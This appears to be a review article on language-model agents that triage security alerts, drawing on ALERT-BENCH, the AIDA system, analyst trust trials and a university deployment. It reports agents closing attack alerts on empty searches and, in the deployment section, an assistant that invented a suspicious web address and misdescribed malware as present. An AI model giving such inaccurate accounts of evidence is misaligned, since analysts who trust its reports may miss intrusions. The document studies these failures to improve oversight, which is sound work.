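| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 (51.1%) |
| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, using each result to choose the next | 116 (51.6%) |
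| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions before revising its verdict | 158 (70.2%) |

The counts for Self-Refine and ReAct follow from other figures in the paper.

The simplest method, Direct-Prompt, missed the fewest attacks and used the fewest tokens (pieces of text), about 5,100 per alert compared with 33,400 for Chain-of-Verification. Evidence of an attack was often available, since 199 of the 225 attack alerts were escalated by at least one of the five methods. A team could run all five and escalate an alert whenever any of them did. This would catch those 199 attack alerts (88%) but also escalate 143 harmless alerts (14% of the harmless ones).

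### Empty searches

The agents often treated a search that found nothing as evidence that the alert was harmless. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. Across all five methods, agents closed attack alerts 602 times, including 211 times when they had found no records.

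An empty search result shows only that nothing matched that query. More than half of the attack alerts came from directory enumeration, in which an attacker requests many guessed page addresses to see which ones exist. An agent that searches for the exact address in its alert may find no other requests, even if the attacker tried hundreds of other addresses around the same time.

When the agents found no records and closed the alert, they were right 937 times and wrong 211 times, a success rate of 82%. But 82% of the alerts in the sample were harmless, so finding no records was almost no evidence that an alert was harmless. If only one alert in 1,000 came from an attack, closing alerts on this basis would be right about 99.9% of the time, and a team that judged the tool by how often its closures were correct would see no problem.

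More searching did not fix this. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when all its searches returned results, but only 11.9% after two searches returned nothing. Attacks that leave few traces may be harder to judge, which could explain part of the drop.

With each of the five methods, the agents also made roughly as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one, although nobody would check a decision to close. Four of the methods had fewer successful searches before closing. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 successful searches before closing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one.

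### Self-review

Two of the methods had the model review its own verdict, and both introduced more errors than they corrected. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 wrong verdicts but made 132 correct ones wrong.

The two reviews increased opposite kinds of error. Self-Refine raised the number of harmless alerts escalated from 8 to 65, while Chain-of-Verification reduced the number of attack alerts caught from 121 to 67. In 74 of its 95 changes, Self-Refine retrieved no new records and only reinterpreted the ones it already had.

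In *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025), agents answered questions by searching 57 tables of logs from a fictional company. GPT-4o did better when it could retry, but the gain seems to have come from the extra attempts rather than from self-criticism. It scored 0.354 out of 1 with a single ReAct attempt, and 0.563 when it could criticise a failed attempt and try again, up to three attempts in all. It also scored 0.563 when it retried without criticism. In both cases the test told the agent when it had failed, and there is no such feedback when triaging an alert queue.

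### AIDA, role by role

Tsegai and colleagues used these findings to design AIDA, a system that divides each investigation among four components. The components share a record of the evidence and decisions. They can add entries to this record but can't change existing ones.

The Strategist is a model that decides what to search for. It can run up to five searches in a round, then must give a verdict and cite evidence for it. According to its instructions, closing an alert is the higher-stakes decision, and finding no related activity does not show that an alert is harmless, because the alert itself may be the only sign of a scan.

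The Executor, which is ordinary software, runs the searches and logs whether each one returned records, found nothing or failed. This prevents a model from reporting a failed search as one that found nothing.

The Adversary is a model that sees the proposed verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It can agree with the verdict, object that the evidence contradicts it, or object that a specific piece of evidence is missing.

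The Judge, also a model, reads the verdict, the objection and the evidence, then decides. It can close an alert only if there is an innocent explanation or the alert's own contents show no sign of an attack. If important evidence is missing, it can ask for another round, up to three in total.

One harmless alert concerned a successful login to a mail server. The Strategist found seven logins to the same account within three minutes and proposed, with 95% confidence, that this was an attack. The Adversary objected that there had been no failed logins and no logins from outside the internal network, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge closed the alert.

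On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 attack alerts (3.1%), compared with 91 for Direct-Prompt. AIDA escalated 230 alerts (18.4% of the total), 12 of which were harmless. It took about 13 seconds and cost about $0.11 per alert, so triaging 10,000 alerts a day would cost roughly $1,100 daily.

### Which part of AIDA helped

The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, and each time the Strategist had recommended escalating a harmless alert. The Adversary and the Judge therefore reduced false alarms from 43 to 12, but they caught none of the attacks that the Strategist had missed. No alert needed a second round.

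Tsegai and colleagues also removed the roles one at a time, on a subset of 300 alerts.

| Version | Attack alerts caught (of 54) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 246) | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 50 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 51 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 52 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 50 | 1 | 36,988 |

Only the Judge had a statistically clear benefit. The Adversary more than doubled the cost without a proven gain. The Strategist alone caught as many attacks as the full system, using less than a fifth of the tokens.

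The large drop in missed attacks therefore probably came from the way the Strategist worked, and perhaps mostly from its instructions. The study did not test the five earlier methods with those instructions added. A team that already has a triage agent could try adding them first, because that takes almost no work.

### How hard the test was

ALERT-BENCH may also be easier than these results suggest. Two Wazuh rules that react to requests a web server rejects as faulty produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A one-line filter that escalated alerts from those two rules and closed all others would have caught 220 attacks with no false alarms, which is more attacks and fewer false alarms than AIDA.

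The filter would fail in most real organisations, where broken links and badly written programs constantly cause such errors. But the sample contains no harmless alerts from these rules, so it can't show whether AIDA would distinguish a broken link from a scan.

Nearly all the attack alerts came from reconnaissance, the stage in which an attacker looks for a way in. AIDA caught 217 of the 220 alerts from directory enumeration or scans of the publishing software WordPress. It missed four of the other five, including one of the two in which the attacker was gaining higher privileges on a machine. Five alerts are too few to establish a miss rate, but missing an intruder who is already inside usually matters more than missing a scan.

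Tsegai and colleagues also tested AIDA on the alerts that had inspired its design, although they adjusted its instructions on 170 other alerts from the same recording. They then ran it on a second recording with different attacks, where it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and escalated 2 of 317 harmless ones. These results are encouraging, but the sample is small. For the attack alert it missed, the Strategist searched for a page address that appeared only once in a directory enumeration, so it found only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge both relied on this poor search and accepted its evidence, so having separate reviewers did little to help.

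Results also depended heavily on the model. On the 300-alert subset, Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, matched GPT-4.1. Gemma4 31B caught all 54 attack alerts but escalated 31 harmless ones. Llama 3.1 8B caught only 5 of the 54 attack alerts.

### One attack in 1,000 alerts

In ALERT-BENCH, 18% of the alerts came from attacks. The share is usually far lower in a real stream, which reduces precision, as the formula in the first section shows. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 alerts come from attacks and that each method keeps the error rates it had in the benchmark.

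| | Direct-Prompt | AIDA |
|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts escalated | 60 | 97 |
| Attack alerts closed | 40 | 3 |
| Harmless alerts escalated | 98 | 1,173 |
| Share of escalations that are real | 38% | 8% |

AIDA's precision falls from 95% in the benchmark to about 8%. Its false positive rate is estimated from only 12 alerts, so the true precision could plausibly be from 5% to 13%. Direct-Prompt's false positive rate is even less certain because it is estimated from a single harmless alert.

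An analyst using AIDA would read about 13 escalated alerts for each real one, instead of 1,000. But people who find that 12 of every 13 alerts are harmless may start to skim. Liu and Gao note, citing earlier research on automation, that false alarms often lead people to stop using an automated aid.

The Judge and the Adversary matter more in this stream than in the benchmark. Without them, the Strategist's 43 false alarms would become about 4,200, and only about 2% of escalations would be real.

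### Other benchmarks

Models do better when someone else has already found the evidence. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 135 alerts and supplied the network traffic behind each one. GPT-5 judged 52 of 55 attack alerts and all 80 harmless ones correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 54 of the attack alerts and 73 of the harmless ones correctly. These models are newer than GPT-4.1, so the supplied evidence is only part of the reason for the better scores. In full investigations with several questions each, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered everything correctly in only 8 of 25 cases, and no other model did better.

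GPT-5's perfect score on 80 harmless alerts is limited evidence, because a tool that wrongly escalated 4% of harmless alerts would still have about a 4% chance of matching it. If one alert in 1,000 were an attack, only about 2% of that tool's escalations would be real attacks. It would take a test with thousands of harmless alerts to show that most escalations would be real.

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) uses records of investigations from live operations centres. Its system sends each alert to agents that each specialise in one kind of problem, such as a user logging in from two places too far apart to travel between in the time. It escalates the alert if any agent recommends doing so. The false positive rate was 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools, but each alert took about 152 seconds instead of 45.

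If 14.2% is the share of harmless alerts that the system escalated, fewer than 1% of its escalations in the stream above would be real attacks, even if it caught every attack. But the paper doesn't clearly define the rate, and its main results don't include the share of attacks missed. Some of the researchers work for Fluency Security, a security company.

Scores on log searches have risen quickly, from 0.338 for GPT-4.1 to 0.606 for Claude Opus 4.5 in the test by Wu, Velazco and colleagues. The best models of late 2026 would therefore probably miss fewer attacks in ALERT-BENCH than GPT-4.1 did, but Tsegai and colleagues tested none of them.

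*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) tests models with multiple-choice questions about malware logs and threat reports. Models answered 23–34% of the malware questions and 43–53% of the threat-report questions correctly. An answer counted only if the model chose every correct option and no others, so the scores are lower than they would be with partial credit. The questions test skills that analysts need, but not the decision to close an alert.

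### How far analysts trust the verdict

When an analyst reviews a model's verdicts, the model's mistakes matter only if the analyst accepts them. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested whether analysts do so. Each of 167 security analysts judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Some analysts saw the verdict and explanation of an AI agent made by Microsoft, where Bono works, while a control group worked without it. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono gave some of them false verdicts with plausible explanations.

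Analysts who saw a false "not malicious" verdict missed the malicious email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for the control group. False "malicious" verdicts had no clear effect. Analysts accepted 54% of them, but the control group wrongly judged 48% of the same emails malicious without seeing those verdicts.

Researchers call this kind of over-reliance automation bias. Liu and Gao distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the aid did not flag. Liu and Gao found a similar asymmetry in code audits, where false assurances misled models more easily than false alarms did. Bono's analysts had some reason to trust the agent, since he had told them its "not malicious" verdicts were right 95% of the time.

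Microsoft's product closes emails without human review if it judges them harmless. Bono argues that his results support this practice, because analysts mostly agree with those verdicts. Judging by his figures, however, review would still catch many mistakes. About 12% of the reported emails in his sample were malicious. An agent that catches 80% of these, a rate he says is close to Microsoft's internal measurements, would wrongly close about 24 of every 1,000 reported emails. Analysts would catch about 13 of the 24 if they saw the agent's verdict, and about 20 if they did not.

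Someone would have to read roughly 880 closed emails to find them, so the review might not be worth the effort. It would take less work to review a sample and hide the agent's verdict until the analyst has decided. Liu and Gao cite research in which deciding first reduced people's over-reliance on AI.

### A live operations centre

According to *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), few studies examine how a tool's signals about its own reliability affect analysts' decisions to escalate. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence from real work in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*. Two of the researchers spent 14 months as analysts in a university's operations centre and built an assistant that gathers evidence and drafts reports. It ran mostly on GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open model. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 alerts between late April and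 the end of July 2026.

The analysts reused some or all of the draft text for 98 alerts (91%) but kept the verdict for only 72 (67%). Most of the changes made the verdict less alarming. Of the 40 alerts that the assistant labeled uncertain, analysts closed 26 as benign. Fifteen of those came from the same rule, which detects a service that makes private computers reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students at the university often use this service, but the assistant had no way to look that up.

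The published counts also imply that analysts kept all 38 of the assistant's "benign" verdicts. Those verdicts may all have been right, but nobody checked them independently, and Bono's analysts were least likely to question verdicts of this kind.

Analysts did catch other errors. In one report, the assistant described malware as present on a computer, though the alert had mentioned it only as background. In another, it invented a suspicious web address in the format the detection rule looks for. The analyst discovered this by asking where the address came from. For 12 alerts, the assistant's searches found no information about the device, user or data involved, and analysts added it by hand.

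Screenshots made the assistant's evidence easier to check. In its first four weeks, analysts used it on only three alerts, partly because they did not trust its written summaries of what other tools had returned. The researchers then had ordinary software capture an image of each results page, so the model could not invent the images. After this change, analysts used the assistant on the other 105 alerts and kept at least some of the images for 90% of them. Use was voluntary, so analysts may have chosen alerts they expected the assistant to handle well.

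### What the tools may do alone

The university's assistant can only read data, not close alerts or disable accounts, so a failed investigation wastes time but changes nothing. Microsoft's agent can close reported emails by itself. AIDA closes alerts in the benchmark, but Tsegai and colleagues present it as support for analysts and recommend human review of high-impact decisions. Attackers write some of the text these tools read, such as emails and web addresses in server logs, which is another reason to limit what a tool can do without approval.

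A tool needs at least as much testing before it is allowed to close alerts as before it is allowed to disable accounts, even though closing an alert changes nothing on the network. If the tool wrongly disables an account, the owner will complain, but nobody is likely to notice a wrongly closed alert.

Checking a random sample of closed alerts would reveal very little, because at AIDA's error rates, with one attack in 1,000 alerts, only about one closed alert in 32,000 would be a missed attack. A team can learn more by staging harmless versions of known attacks on its own network and counting how many of the resulting alerts the tool closes. These tests should include the later stages of an intrusion, which are almost absent from ALERT-BENCH's main sample.
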